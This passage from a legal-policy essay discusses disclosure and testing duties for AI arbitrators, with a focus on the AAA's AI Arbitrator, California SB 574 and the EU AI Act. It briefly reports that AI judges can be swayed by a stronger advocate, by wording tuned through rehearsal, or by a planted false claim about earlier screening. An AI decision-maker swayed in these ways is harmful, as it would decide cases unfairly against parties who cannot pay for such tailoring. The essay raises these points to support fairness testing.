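The number of cases depends on the size of lean that the tester wants to detect and on how often the two sets of decisions differ. Let *d* be the lean, meaning the difference in one side's win rate, and *q* the share of cases on which the decisions disagree. Suppose the tester accepts a 5% risk of a false alarm and wants an 80% chance of catching a real lean. The number of cases is then approximately

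n = [1.96√q + 0.84√(q − d²)]² / d²

If two models disagree on 20% of cases, with a lean of 10 percentage points between them, the first term is 1.96 × √0.20, or 0.877, and the second is 0.84 × √0.19, or 0.366. The square of their sum is about 1.55, and dividing it by 0.01 gives 155 cases. The models should pick different winners in about 31 of those cases, split roughly 23 to 8.

| Share of cases on which the decisions differ | Cases needed to detect a 10-point lean | Cases needed to detect a 5-point lean |
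|---|---|---|
| 15% | 116 | 469 |
| 20% | 155 | 626 |
| 30% | 234 | 940 |

Detecting a lean half as large takes roughly four times as many cases. The same formula applies when comparing two versions, an original file with its swapped copy, or a model with a human benchmark, as long as both sets of decisions concern the same cases. The exact test is slightly stricter than this approximation, so a careful tester would add a few more cases.

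By this measure, the Lemon experiment was large enough to detect a shift of 9 points but would probably have missed a smaller one. With disagreement on 11% of cases, reliably detecting a 5-point lean takes about 343 cases. With 99 cases, the chance of detecting it is one in three at best. An institution that runs a hundred cases and reports no significant lean has therefore not shown that its model is neutral, and it should publish the interval around its estimate with the result.

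Repeat runs reduce the noise within each case, and therefore the number of accidental disagreements, but they do not count as extra cases. Fifty runs of 20 disputes produce a thousand decisions, yet they show how the model behaves in only 20 disputes.

Comparing models on different cases takes far more cases than testing them on the same ones. An institution might compare last year's awards, from an old version, with this year's, from a new one. It would need about 388 awards under each version to detect a rise in the company's win rate from 50% to 60%, and about 1,565 to detect a rise to 55%. Even then, the disputes may have changed between the two years. Keeping a few hundred closed files and running every new version on them before that version decides a live case takes less work and gives a clearer answer.

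## Deciding what to disclose about a model

Anyone running such a test needs to know which version and configuration will decide the case. In *Generative Gap Filling*, the law professors Yonathan Arbel and David Hoffman propose that a lawyer who offers a model's reading of a contract as evidence in court should disclose the model, its version, the prompt, the system instructions, the run settings, and whether the model could search the web or use other tools. The opposing lawyer can then repeat the query.

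An AI decision-maker needs a longer list of disclosures, because a party also wants to know who profits from the system and how it has decided past cases. Some items can be disclosed with almost no expense or loss of secrecy, while others are expensive to provide or reveal a good deal of confidential information.

### The model and its exact version

The names of the service provider and the model are the easiest items to disclose. They let a party look up published tests of the model and check whether its opponent does business with the developer. To run its own test, the party needs the exact version, as the Lemon cases showed. The developer's dated identifier would also help the party show later that the provider had switched models.

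The provider may not know which version of a model its tool uses. Diana Didia, chief information and innovation officer of the American Arbitration Association (AAA), observes in the AAA's *Designing AI for Trust in Dispute Resolution* (2026) that many organizations cannot see which models their tools run on. A provider may rent a legal tool from a supplier that rents the model from a developer. The provider can promise to disclose the version only if its contract requires the supplier to report every change.

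### Instructions, training and settings

The full instructions show a party how the provider has told the model to treat missing records, unclear terms and the burden of proof, and what the model reads before it reaches the evidence. *Grounded but Not Immune* (2026) found that a false claim about an earlier screening could change an AI judge's verdict even when the judge could inspect the evidence. A provider that gives its model a preliminary score or summary should therefore say so. However, disclosing the full instructions also lets competitors copy them and parties write their submissions to suit them.

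Added training is harder to disclose, because the material often consists of other people's confidential disputes. Travers Smith's *AI arbitrators* reports that the AAA trained its AI Arbitrator on more than 1,500 construction awards. A subcontractor facing that system would want to know which years and kinds of dispute the awards covered, how often subcontractors won, and whether its opponent was a party in any of the cases. If the arbitrators who wrote those awards were sceptical of claims for delay, the model may have learned to treat such claims the same way. The provider can give counts by year, kind of dispute and winner without releasing the awards.

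A dated list of the model's reference documents lets a party check that the law is current and object to a source before the model relies on it. Disclosing the list is easy unless the collection is private or licensed.

Disclosing sampling settings mostly helps someone who is repeating a test, while the number of runs matters more to an ordinary party. A provider that runs the model five times and picks one draft has made a choice about the case, and the parties should know how it chose.

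### Commercial ties

A party can use a list of commercial ties to check whether anyone behind the model has a stake in the outcome. That group can be large. QuantumBlack, the AI division of the consulting firm McKinsey, helped develop the AAA's system, so a party might reasonably ask whether its opponent is a McKinsey client. Disclosing such a tie does not settle whether it should disqualify the model.

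California already regulates such ties for arbitration companies. Section 1281.92, in the California Legislature's *2023 California Code* (2023), bars a company from administering a consumer arbitration if it has a financial interest in a party or a party's lawyer, or had one in the past year. The bar also applies when a party or lawyer has an interest in the company. A disclosure rule could require the model's developer to report the same kinds of interest.

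A developer with millions of business customers can't list them all in every case. The provider could send the developer the two parties' names and ask whether either is a customer, but that would reveal a confidential dispute to an outsider. It would be safer for the developer to publish its main investors, its significant shareholdings and its largest customers, and for the provider to check the parties against that list.

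### Test results

A party to a small claim can rarely afford to test a model, so it may have only the provider's own test results. Those results are useful only if the provider also states which version it tested, how many files it used and of what kind, how it chose the human benchmark, the margin of error, and who paid for the test.

Besides any tendency to favour consumers or companies, it is worth reporting how much the quality of the advocate affects a model's decisions, because this matters to consumers without a lawyer. *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* measured this effect. Oisin Suttle and David Lillis took 15 appeals on which human judges had split, had four models of different ability write the arguments, and gave them to 20 judge models and settings. Depending on the judge, the stronger advocate won between 58% and 71% of the time on average.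 In the most uneven pairing, one judge ruled for the stronger advocate more than 90% of the time. In Legal Futures' *Groundbreaking test finds AI judges "too persuadable"*, the two researchers call for anyone evaluating a legal AI tool to measure and disclose this weakness, and Suttle points out that it favours whoever can pay for the best advocates.

A low persuadability score is not always good, however, because a model may resist a skilled advocate either because it has formed its own view or because it can't tell a good argument from a bad one. GPT-5-nano, at its lowest reasoning setting, was among the least persuadable judges, but it showed a clear preference for one side in only about half of the cases. Suttle and Lillis suspect that it often chose at random or by the order of the arguments. The provider should therefore publish the results of repeated and swapped runs next to any persuadability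 score.

### Past outcomes

Outcome data let a party see how people in its position have fared under the same system, and California has required something close to this for years. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 707* (2019) contains the current form of section 1281.96 of the Code of Civil Procedure. At least quarterly, a private arbitration company must publish a searchable report on every consumer arbitration of the past five years. For each case, the report must give:

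- the company's name, whether it brought or answered the claim, and how often it has used the same arbitration provider before
- the type of dispute and whether the consumer had a lawyer
- who prevailed, how much the claimant asked for and how much the arbitrator awarded
- how the case ended, for example by settlement, withdrawal or an award after a hearing
- the arbitrator's name and fee, and how the parties shared the fee

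JAMS's *Consumer Case Information* shows that the duty is workable, since JAMS offers the data as a spreadsheet and updates it every quarter. The section requires the arbitrator's name but not a model. Adding columns for the model's version and configuration would let anyone compare outcomes before and after an update.

These data can mislead because the section counts anyone with a net monetary recovery as a prevailing party, so a consumer who claimed $5,000 and received $50 appears as a winner. Settlements also distort the win rate. Suppose 100 consumers bring claims, 50 deserve to win, and the company settles with 40 of those 50. A decision-maker that made no mistakes would rule for the company in 50 of the remaining 60 cases, or 83%. Outcome data can't replace a proper test, but they can show that one is warranted, especially when the win rate moves sharply after an update.

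The other weakness is poor compliance. In *Arbitration Reporting in California*, Waldron, Yundt and colleagues identified 32 firms that appeared to offer consumer arbitration in the state. Eleven met the section's content requirements, and only three of those also fully complied with its rules on format, timing and depth. The section sets no penalty for failing to publish. A rule for AI decision-makers could make publication a condition of deciding consumer cases.

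### How often the reviewer changed the draft

Travers Smith suggests that parties would want to know, for each case, whether the human reviewer confirmed or overturned the AI's decision and why. The AAA had not said whether it would disclose this to them when Travers Smith wrote, shortly before the AI Arbitrator's launch.

The overall rate at which reviewers change a model's drafts doesn't show how many errors they miss. Reviewers will change 5% of drafts if the model gets 10% wrong and they catch half of the errors, or if it gets 5% wrong and they catch them all. To tell these cases apart, a provider can occasionally give reviewers a draft with a planted error and report how many they catch. It should also report changes of winner separately from changes to the sum or the wording.

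Telling parties in each case whether the reviewer changed the model's draft is riskier than publishing overall rates. A loser who learns that the first draft was in their favor will feel cheated, even if the reviewer was right to change it, and a reviewer who expects that reaction may leave doubtful drafts alone. Publishing how often reviewers change drafts, and how often they catch errors planted to test them, would give parties most of the benefit without that pressure.

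### When to disclose

| Stage | What to disclose | What a party can still do |
|---|---|---|
| In the contract | The provider, whether AI drafts or decides, and how the provider will choose and update the version | Negotiate, or refuse to sign |
| Before the parties consent to AI in a particular case | The whole list, including test results and past outcomes | Choose a human arbitrator |
| At appointment | The exact version and configuration, ties to these parties, and the human reviewer's name | Object |
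| In the award | The version that ran, the number of runs, and any change since appointment | Compare the award with the earlier notice |

Disclosure is most valuable just before a party consents to AI in a particular dispute, because the party knows what the case is about and can still refuse. Georgetown Law's *AI Arbitration* explains that both sides must opt in to the AAA's AI service, and that otherwise the AAA's ordinary procedures apply. A customer already bound by a clause in a phone contract has no such choice when a dispute arises. For that customer, notice when the AI is appointed matters more, but it helps only if the rules allow the customer to object.

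Arbel and Hoffman expect parties to write "Choice of Model" clauses, which name the model that will interpret their contract. The contract may be years older than the dispute. If the clause gives no version, Arbel and Hoffman would read it to include later versions, much as a contract that refers to an industry standard can include its revisions. Parties who want a fixed version would have to say so.

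That default is convenient but risky when the decision-maker is an AI. Anyone can read the revised text of a standard, but a new version of a model may treat missing evidence differently without any announcement. If the clause instead fixes the version, the developer may have retired it by the time a dispute arises. A better clause would name a version and allow a successor only after the provider has run both on the same closed case files and sent the parties the results.

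### When a version changes mid-case

Google withdrew Gemini 3 Pro before Suttle and Lillis could test the effect of reversing the arguments. They switched to Gemini 3.1 Pro and first reran the original prompts on it to get a baseline. An institution needs to run its closed files on the old version before the provider withdraws it, because no one can do so afterwards.

Didia agrees that an institution must revalidate its system when the underlying model changes. Revalidation protects users in general, but parties to a pending case also need to hear about the change. The next step should depend on how far the case has gone.

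If a new version replaces the model before it has produced a draft, the provider should announce the new version, send its test results and treat the change as a new appointment. The new version should work from the parties' documents rather than the old version's summary, which may have left out a record that one side relies on. This takes extra time because the parties have to check a second summary.

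If a complete draft exists, the human reviewer should work from it, because running the new version as well would give the provider two results to choose from. If a party rejects the new version before there is a draft, the simplest answer is for a person to decide the case, and a service like the AAA's already has a person involved.

A change in the instructions can matter as much as a change of model, so the same rules should apply to both. If an urgent security repair leaves no time to consult the parties first, the provider can pause the case, tell both sides the same day and consult them before resuming.

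### A specimen for a small claim

In this invented case, Dana Reyes claims $640 from Northway Appliances for a refrigerator that failed after five months. Every name and number in the notice is fictional.

| Item | Notice to both parties, 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|
| Who decides | An AI model drafts the award. Priya Shah, a human arbitrator, reads the file, may change anything in the draft, and signs it. |
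| Provider and model | Harbour Disputes runs the service. Larch AI developed the model, Tern. |
| Version | Tern 3.2, release of 20 January 2026. Harbour will not change it in this case without telling you first. |
| Instructions | Attached in full (two pages). They say that if a record is missing, the model must consider which side should have kept it. |
| Added training | 1,900 consumer awards from 2015 to 2024. Consumers recovered money in 46% of them. Northway was not a party to any. |
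| Reference documents | The state's consumer sales law as of 1 October 2026, and Harbour's rules. |
| Settings | Three separate runs at temperature zero. The majority result becomes the draft, and Ms Shah sees all three. |
| Commercial ties | Northway has had 61 earlier cases with Harbour. Its parent company buys computing services from Larch. |
| Test results | On 300 closed files, Tern found for the consumer in 126 and a majority of three human arbitrators did so in 138. They disagreed on 40 files. The gap is 4 percentage points (95% interval: from 8 points against consumers to about zero). Harbour paid for the test. |
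| Past outcomes | Tern 3.2 has drafted 212 awards here since 1 March 2026. Consumers recovered money in 88, and half of those recovered at least 60% of their claim. |
| Human changes | In those 212 cases, reviewers changed the winner in 6, only the sum in 19, only the wording in 97 and nothing in 90. They caught 13 of 20 planted errors. |
| Practice runs | Each side may try its case on the model three times, free of charge. |
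| Questions and objections | Write to Harbour's registrar. You do not need a lawyer. |

Reyes would probably notice Northway's 61 earlier cases and the seven planted errors that reviewers missed. A lawyer might spend longer on the test, because 300 files were too few to rule out an 8-point lean against consumers. Most of the notice would be identical in every case Harbour handles with this version, so after the first notice only the ties and a few names would need new work.

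### Shopping for a model and rehearsing against it

Naming the model may encourage parties to shop for a favourable one. Parties already do this with human arbitrators by studying their careers and writings. The practice is tolerable because the other side can do the same or has to agree to the appointment. It becomes unfair when one side chooses for both, as when a company tests ten models and writes the one that favours it most into a million customer contracts. Hiding the name would not stop the company, which already knows it, but would keep customers from learning which model it chose. If a neutral institution makes the choice, it can limit shopping by drawing a model at random from a published list and naming it at appointment.

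Parties may also tailor their submissions to a known model. The law firm Dechert already advises clients to prepare documents for the AI Arbitrator with clear headings, logically ordered exhibits and short position statements. These would help a human reader too, but a party can also use trial and error to find wording that wins only because it exploits a quirk of the model.

The AAA's Resolution Simulator makes such trials possible. The AAA announced it on 4 March 2026 as a tool for construction disputes that uses "the same reasoning and analysis as the AI Arbitrator" (American Arbitration Association, 2026). Its *Resolution Simulator* page adds commercial cases and gives August as the launch date. One party uploads the arguments and evidence for both sides, corrects the AI's summary of the issues and receives a non-binding simulated decision. No human arbitrator takes part. The AAA suggests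 using the tool to test strategies before, during or outside a binding arbitration.

Rehearsal helps a party only if the model responds consistently to the way the party argues, and the results on persuadability suggest that many models do. Suppose instead that a party has a 30% chance of winning a close case in each run, whatever it writes. If it tries five drafts, it has an 83% chance of seeing at least one win, but the winning draft will still have only a 30% chance in the real case. Rehearsal also depends on the party's guess about what the other side will say, and it predicts the AI's draft decision, which a human may then change.

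Equal access partly addresses the worry. If both sides can rehearse, neither has secret knowledge of the tribunal, and a small contractor may learn at little expense that its claim is weak. But a company with hundreds of similar disputes can spread the cost of learning over all of them, while an opponent with a single case starts with no experience of the model. Even when both sides rehearse equally well, they put some of their effort into tailoring their cases to the model instead of proving the facts. The provider could narrow the gap by giving each side the same small number of free runs once a case begins and telling both that the tool exists.

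None of this justifies concealing the model's name, which a user of the Simulator doesn't need in order to rehearse. Concealing it would mainly hinder an independent tester checking whether the system favours one side. The case for disclosing the full instructions is less clear, because they could help a party write manipulative text. A provider might reasonably show them only to a neutral tester.

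### Trade secrets

A provider may have spent heavily on its instructions and training material, and a competitor could copy the instructions quickly. This is a serious reason to limit who sees them, but it doesn't apply to the model's name and version, the commercial ties or the record of outcomes.

If parts of the configuration are secret, the provider can let an independent expert inspect all of it under a duty of confidence and report anything relevant to fairness. The provider can also publish a cryptographic hash of the instructions, a short code computed from the text. The code doesn't reveal the wording, but changing even one comma would produce a different code. If the code in the award matches the one in the notice of appointment, the parties know that the provider used the same instructions throughout.

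If a provider refuses even a confidential inspection, it should withdraw the system as a decision-maker, just as a human arbitrator must withdraw when confidentiality prevents a necessary disclosure. The provider can still sell the system as a research aid or forecasting tool.

### Information that consumers cannot use

Few people with a $60 claim will read about sampling temperatures, but they need no expertise to understand whether a person reads the file, how often the company has had cases with the provider before, and how other consumers' cases turned out. The provider can put those facts on the first page and the technical details in an attachment.

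The attachment is useful even if the consumer never opens it. A consumer group, journalist or regulator can combine the notices from thousands of cases and test the model version listed in them. A lawyer who finds that the model tends to favor one side can help every later claimant. California's reports are useful for the same reason, since a pattern across five years of cases matters more than any single entry.

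The objection is strongest when consumers have little bargaining power. A consumer may fully understand the notice and still have to accept the clause to get a phone. Disclosure helps that consumer only if it comes with a right to object or to choose a human decision-maker.

Disclosure may also make people less willing to accept a decision. *AI and the Erosion of Law’s Moral Authority* reports experiments in which people granted a judicial opinion less moral authority the more AI had contributed to it. Arbitration awards may not be affected in the same way, since few people look to them for moral guidance. If awards do lose respect, that harms the provider, but it hardly justifies keeping the parties ignorant of what they are agreeing to.

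### Does human review make the model irrelevant?

The American Arbitration Association calls the human role "central" in *The AAA® AI Arbitrator* (2026) and advertises "100% Human Judgment". If a qualified person really decides each case afresh, it matters little which model wrote the draft, just as parties seldom ask which assistant prepared a judge's notes. The objection depends on how independent reviewers are in practice, which researchers have measured in several settings.

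Some of the evidence favours the objection. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on judges and AI, concludes that decision aids have had a "modest or nonexistent" effect on pretrial and sentencing decisions. But most of those aids gave the judge a risk score, which is easy to set aside. A draft award supplies the winner, the sum and the reasons, and a reviewer who disagrees has to write replacements. The review also lists several studies in which seeing a number beforehand moved judges' own figures towards it, and a draft award usually contains such a number.

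Officials in Catalonia seem to defer much more. *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* (Agudo, Liberal and colleagues, 2024) cites a report that they disagree only 3.2% of the time with RisCanvi, a tool that predicts whether prisoners will reoffend. Yet fewer than two in ten of the prisoners it rates as high risk reoffend. The officials may share the tool's caution, so their high agreement does not prove blind deference. Agudo and colleagues therefore ran experiments with known right answers.

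In one study, 150 people in Spain judged three criminal cases with advice from a fictitious AI system. The advice was right in the first two cases and wrong in the third. Half of the participants gave their own judgment before seeing the advice, and the other half gave it afterwards. In the third case, 66.2% of those who judged first were correct, compared with 36.8% of those who had already seen the wrong advice.

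When the first group then saw the advice and could revise its answers, its accuracy fell to 43.2%. That was not significantly better than the other group's 34.2% with the advice, so making a judgment in advance gave only weak protection. Only 25 of the 150 people accepted the wrong verdict outright, while 67 chose a "medium" probability of guilt. An arbitrator can compromise in a similar way when setting a sum, but not when naming a winner.

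When the advice was right, 63.2% of participants who saw it first judged both of the first two cases correctly, compared with 35.1% of those who judged alone. Reviewers therefore do better or worse depending on the quality of the model, which makes the choice of model more important. The participants were members of the public working online, and experienced arbitrators might resist bad advice better.

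Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, found better results in a more realistic legal task. They trained 66 law students to check whether debt collectors had met the requirements for a judgment against someone who had not responded to the claim. The half who received AI recommendations with quotations from the file were 6.0% more accurate and 25.9% faster than the others. They caught most of the AI's mistakes but accepted some that unaided students would have avoided.

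The quotations probably explain much of this success. A student who reads that the last payment was on 4 December 2022 can open the cited page and check the date. Citations give a reviewer much less help with a judgment, such as whether Lemon or its customer should lose when the authentication records are missing, because the answer isn't on any page. The time available also matters, and the students had ten minutes for each case, while the court's staff average about four.

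The largest experiment did not measure whether an AI assistant's drafts change who wins. In *Courts of Tomorrow*, Mehmood, Goessmann and Ash (2026) randomly assigned 1,559 Pakistani judges to different combinations of training and access to an AI assistant, JudgeGPT. Opinions by judges with access contained more AI-generated text. In districts with a typical share of judges who had both access and specific training, courts resolved 6.3% more cases, and appeals fell slightly. The judges mainly used the assistant to clarify legal concepts and help with drafting. A stable appeal rate would be weak evidence about arbitration, where appeals on the merits are rare.

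The experiments suggest that reviewers catch many errors, especially those they can check against a page, but that a draft still influences them. Even this limited influence makes the model's identity relevant. If two models pick different winners in ten cases out of a hundred, and reviewers follow the draft in only four of those ten, the choice of model determines the winner in four cases.

The order of work may strengthen the influence. As Dechert describes the AAA's process, the human arbitrator considers the AI's summary and the parties' comments on it, directs the AI to write a legal analysis and a draft award, and then revises the draft. This process does not require the arbitrator to reach an independent view before seeing the draft. Nielsen, Swoopes and Glassman argue in *Law is vulnerable to AI influence; interface design can help* that screen design also affects how judges use a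 model's output.

A provider could ask reviewers to record a provisional winner and sum before they open the draft. The results from Spain suggest that this would protect accuracy only a little, but the provider could then compare the provisional views with the final awards and report how often reviewers changed their minds after reading the draft, and in whose favour.

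## What current rules and laws require parties to be told

The main American and European rules require some disclosure, but none requires a provider to send a notice as full as the one in the hypothetical Reyes case. Much of the required disclosure concerns the person who signs the award. The AAA's AI Arbitrator is the best example, because the AAA has published its rules, an outline of the process and notes on software changes.

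### The AI Arbitrator, from filing to award

The service now handles commercial as well as construction disputes if there are only two parties and all the evidence is in documents. The American Arbitration Association's *AI Led Arbitration Rules* (2026), which took effect on 18 February 2026, set out the procedure. A claimant pays $2,500, which covers the AAA's fees and the human arbitrator's pay, and files a short account of the dispute, the sum it wants and any existing arbitration clause. The other side has ten business days to agree to the service. If it refuses, the AAA refunds the claimant. If the contract had already committed the case to the AAA, the case then moves to the AAA's ordinary procedures.

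Each side then submits its arguments, evidence and legal authorities, with ten business days for each submission. The AI summarizes the material, and the parties check that it has understood them. Next, the AI summarizes the whole case, with a timeline and the key issues, and both sides can add comments for the human arbitrator to read.

*All rise for JudgeGPT* (Feiner, 2026), an article in The Verge, describes the rest of the process. The arbitrator reads the summaries and comments, then approves or edits each key issue on a series of screens. The AI writes an analysis of every issue, and the arbitrator adds comments. The AI then drafts an award with reasons, referring to AAA handbooks in which human arbitrators describe how they evaluate different parts of a case.

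The arbitrator can approve, edit or rewrite any part of the draft. The award is due five business days after the parties' deadline for comments. This final review is short compared with the up to eight weeks that parties have to file everything when there is no counterclaim. Once the award is issued, the arbitrator can correct only clerical, typographical and calculation errors.

| What the AI produces | Do the parties see it? |
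|---|---|
| Summaries of each side's claims, exhibits and legal authorities | Yes, and they can correct them |
| Summary of the whole case, with a timeline and key issues | Yes, and they can comment |
| Analysis of the key issues | No |
| Draft award | No, only the final award that the arbitrator signs |

The parties can therefore correct what goes into the AI's reasoning but not the reasoning itself. In the $60 Lemon dispute, both versions of Claude could have written the same accurate summary, and the customer and the company would both have approved it. The versions differed on who should lose when evidence is missing, a question that would come up in the issue analysis and draft award in the AAA's process.

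Keeping the draft from the parties is defensible, because human arbitrators don't usually circulate their drafts either, and a party that saw a draft in its favour would oppose any change to it. Neither reason justifies withholding the name of the model.

The American Arbitration Association (AAA) is more forthcoming about software faults. Its *Release Notes* for release 1.6, dated 9 July 2026, list dozens of repairs. One repaired fault had let the award stage use an issue analysis before the AI had finished it. Another had let arbitrators move on to the sums before giving their required feedback on the issues. One of the faults still open could make a case page wrongly show that the claimant had filed no position statement. The AAA asked affected users to get in touch so that it could confirm that the arbitrator had everything.

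The notes are candid and useful to anyone with a pending case. But a party that received its award before July can't tell whether one of the repaired faults affected the award, because the notes don't identify the cases or dates.

### Consent to a decision-maker without a name

Under rule R-2, parties who choose the service consent to have the AI make "a preliminary decision in the case", which the human arbitrator reviews, revises as needed and finalizes. On its product page, the American Arbitration Association describes the tool more mildly, saying it "does not make case decisions on its own". Both descriptions can be true, since a person always signs the award. But R-2 is the text the parties accept, without learning which model will make the preliminary decision.

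Under the same rule, the version of the rules in force on the filing date governs the case to the end. But none of the AAA's rules prevents it from switching AI models between the first submission and the draft award, and the parties might never find out if it did.

The American Arbitration Association already keeps old versions of its rules in a public archive, according to its *AI Led Rules, Forms, and Fees*. A similar page showing which model did which task, and between which dates, would take very little work.

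### A duty that covers only the human

Under Rule R-7, the AI selects a single human arbitrator from the AAA's national roster. The arbitrator must disclose anything that might reasonably raise doubts about their impartiality or independence, including past or present relationships with a party or its representatives. This duty lasts throughout the case. If a party objects on one of the listed grounds, such as bias, the AAA removes the arbitrator and the AI appoints another.

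So the system picks the person who will check its work. Because the rules contain no selection criteria, a party cannot tell whether the system considers, for example, how heavily a candidate edited earlier drafts. Nothing suggests that it does, and publishing the criteria would remove the doubt.

The rules have no equivalent of R-7 for the model. Nobody has to disclose the developer's ties to the parties, and a party has no procedure for objecting to the model or its version. If a party asks which model will draft the award, the AAA or the human arbitrator may well answer but doesn't have to, because R-1 lets them decide what to do when the rules don't address a situation.

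Asking late is risky because a party that dislikes the answer after consenting can leave the service only if the other side agrees or the AAA finds the case unsuitable. The party can request copies of case documents, but the AAA decides which ones are confidential. The parties also agree not to call the arbitrator or any AAA employee, the people most likely to know the version, to testify in court proceedings about the arbitration.

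### What the AAA has published about the model

The July release notes don't name a model. The best public information is Feiner's January 2026 report that the AI Arbitrator was built on OpenAI's models. Knowing the developer is of limited use to a party, because OpenAI's models differed widely in how often they gave the expected answer in Posner and Saran's car accident case. The AAA may also have changed models since January.

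An AI decision-maker may use more than one model. In the American Arbitration Association's *Practical Exposure to AI* (2026), a set of slides for UNCITRAL, Diana Didia listed "task-specific agents" among the main design choices. Each agent could run on a different model. In that case, a useful disclosure would name the model used for each task, especially the issue analysis and the draft award.

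The public knows more about how the developers built the system. McKinsey reports that lawyers and dispute specialists from the AAA annotated more than a thousand old construction cases, and the developers turned arbitrators' working methods into prompts and agents. According to Didia's slides, the AAA also evaluated the system against completed cases before launch. The benchmark is to match human arbitrators rather than to be perfect.

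The AAA told Feiner that a human arbitrator is about as likely to disagree with the AI as with another human arbitrator. That is encouraging, but the rate of disagreement doesn't show whether the AI tends to favour one side. If the AI and a human pick different winners in ten out of a hundred disputes between contractors and building owners, the rate is 10% whether the AI favours the contractor in five of those ten or in all of them.

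The American Arbitration Association's (AAA) public promises about its AI arbitrator have become slightly narrower. *Your Questions Answered About the AAA AI Arbitrator*, from October 2025, promised that parties would always know "how the decision is made". The same sentence on the AAA's current page ends with "what the final decision is". The change may only be editorial, but it replaces a real commitment with one that any arbitrator fulfils by delivering an award. A party that wants more detail can start with the technical overview linked from the current page.

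### California's rule for arbitrators

California's governor signed Senate Bill 574 on 30 September 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. It adds section 1282.1 to the state's Code of Civil Procedure (final text reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 574*, 2026). Under this section, arbitrators may not delegate "any part of their decisionmaking process" to generative AI. Arbitrators who want to rely on AI-generated information from outside the case record must first tell the parties and, where practical, let them comment.

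The disclosure duty is narrow. It would cover an arbitrator who asks a chatbot for the usual price of roofing steel and relies on the answer. An arbitrator who has a model analyse the parties' own documents probably doesn't have to tell them under this section. Where the duty applies, it covers the information and its use, but the text doesn't mention the model or its version.

The AAA's handbooks are a harder case because the AI refers to them when it drafts, but the parties did not submit them. A party could argue that the resulting analysis is AI-generated information from outside the record. The AAA could answer that people wrote the handbooks and that arbitrators have always brought professional knowledge to their cases. Nobody can be sure which argument a court would accept.

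Lawyers face a stricter duty under the same law. They must disclose any use of generative AI to the court for all documents submitted.

The ban on delegation could matter more to the AAA than the disclosure duty. Shortly before the bill passed, ComplexDiscovery's *California lawmakers have days to decide whether to put personal citation verification* identified the main uncertainty, which is whether a person who confirms a machine-drafted outcome has delegated "any part" of the decision. The AAA's rules support the stricter reading, that the person has, because R-2 calls the AI's work a preliminary decision. But the human arbitrator can rewrite every word, and the AAA insists that only the human decides.

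The bill's history leaves the question open. An earlier version would also have barred arbitrators from using AI to replace their independent analysis or delegating to it any task that could influence a decision. A Daily Journal article concluded that this text would make the AI Arbitrator "virtually unusable", and the AAA opposed the bill unless legislators amended it. In August the Assembly's appropriations committee deleted both provisions. A court could infer from the deletions that legislators wanted to leave room for tools like the AAA's.

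But the deletions may have left the ban as broad as before. *SB 574 (Umberg)* (2026), an analysis of the longer text by staff of the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, describes the provisions as mostly restating the basic ban with "various synonyms for 'delegate'".

The most sensible way to distinguish delegating the drafting from delegating the decision is probably by the order of work. An arbitrator who reaches a view on each issue and then has the AI write it up has delegated the drafting, while one who starts from the AI's analysis, makes a few edits and signs has come much closer to delegating part of the decision. Under the AAA's process, the arbitrator reviews the issues before the AI analyses them but doesn't have to record a view on who should win. A provider worried about section 1282.1 could add that requirement.

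The section may apply to few AI Arbitrator cases at first. According to the July release notes, binding arbitration on the platform was already unavailable in California before the bill passed. The notes give no reason. The platform does accept California addresses in non-binding cases. The bill does not specify what happens to an award if an arbitrator breaks the rule, as ComplexDiscovery also observes.

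Litigants in California's courts are entitled to be told even less. The June version of SB 574 would have required judges to disclose whether anyone who researched or drafted a ruling had relied on generative AI. Legislators replaced this with an instruction to the Judicial Council, which makes rules for the courts, to revisit its existing standard. Under that standard, judges are asked only to consider disclosing AI use in content for the public. Los Angeles County's superior court is testing an AI clerk that combines models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, according to the Assembly committee's staff. SB 574 gives litigants there no right to know whether the AI clerk was used in their case or which of its models were used.

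### Could federal law override the California rule?

The Federal Arbitration Act makes arbitration agreements enforceable except on grounds that would invalidate any contract. Federal law overrides conflicting state law (preemption), so a provider could argue that California may not forbid a form of arbitration that both parties chose.

The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 574 (Umberg)* (2026) took up this argument in January. It explains that federal law overrides state rules that interfere with enforcing arbitration agreements or that discriminate against them, openly or covertly. The analysis concludes that the bill should survive because it offers guidelines on using AI in arbitration and does not affect the arbitration of claims.

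That distinction may not hold. In *AT&T Mobility v. Concepcion* (2011), the US Supreme Court struck down a California rule against contract terms that banned class actions. The rule left consumers free to arbitrate, but the Court found that it interfered with the kind of arbitration the contract provided for. Two companies that had agreed to an AI's preliminary decision could object to section 1282.1 on the same ground. They could also argue that California appears suspicious of arbitration because it binds arbitrators by statute while letting the courts write the standard for judges.

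California can reply, with good reason, that the parties still get a quick, private decision based on documents from an arbitrator who is responsible for it, and that keeping the arbitrator in charge arguably protects arbitration. The Supreme Court also accepted in *Volt v. Stanford* (1989) that parties can adopt a state's procedural rules by choosing them in their contract.

The strength of the preemption argument depends on how courts read the ban. The ban hardly conflicts with federal law if an arbitrator may let the AI draft and still make the decision, but the conflict is greatest if the ban shuts down the AI Arbitrator altogether. The disclosure duty is much safer, since the parties keep the procedure they chose. A state could probably require providers to name the model with less legal risk than if it banned the model's use.

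### The EU's AI Act

The EU's AI Act of 2024 places extra duties on the providers and users of "high-risk" systems. Annex III lists systems that help a court research and interpret facts and law or apply the law to a set of facts as high-risk, along with systems that do similar work in alternative dispute resolution, which includes arbitration. Recital 61 limits the second group to proceedings whose outcome, such as a binding award, has legal effects for the parties. The Act can also apply to an American provider if people in the EU use the system's output.

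A provider's system can fall outside the category if it performs only a preparatory task and poses no significant risk. A tool that sorts exhibits by date might qualify, but drafting an award that names the winner would be very hard to describe as preparatory.

For high-risk systems, the Act requires three kinds of disclosure that matter here.

- Under article 26, an organization that uses such a system to make or help make decisions about people must inform them of this. The duty is owed to natural persons, so a construction company could not rely on it.
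- Under article 86, a person who considers that a decision with legal effects has harmed their health, safety or fundamental rights can demand an explanation of the AI's role and the main elements of the decision.
- The provider must record the system's version in technical documentation, but it keeps this for regulators and not for the parties. It must also enter the system in a public EU database, under its trade name and a reference that makes it traceable.

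The database is the closest EU law comes to naming the decision-maker, but it identifies the product, which may not share a name with the model inside it. An entry for "AI Arbitrator" could be accurate without mentioning OpenAI.

The Act originally set these duties to start on 2 August 2026, but EU lawmakers have agreed to postpone them to 2 December 2027.

### The right to an explanation under data protection law

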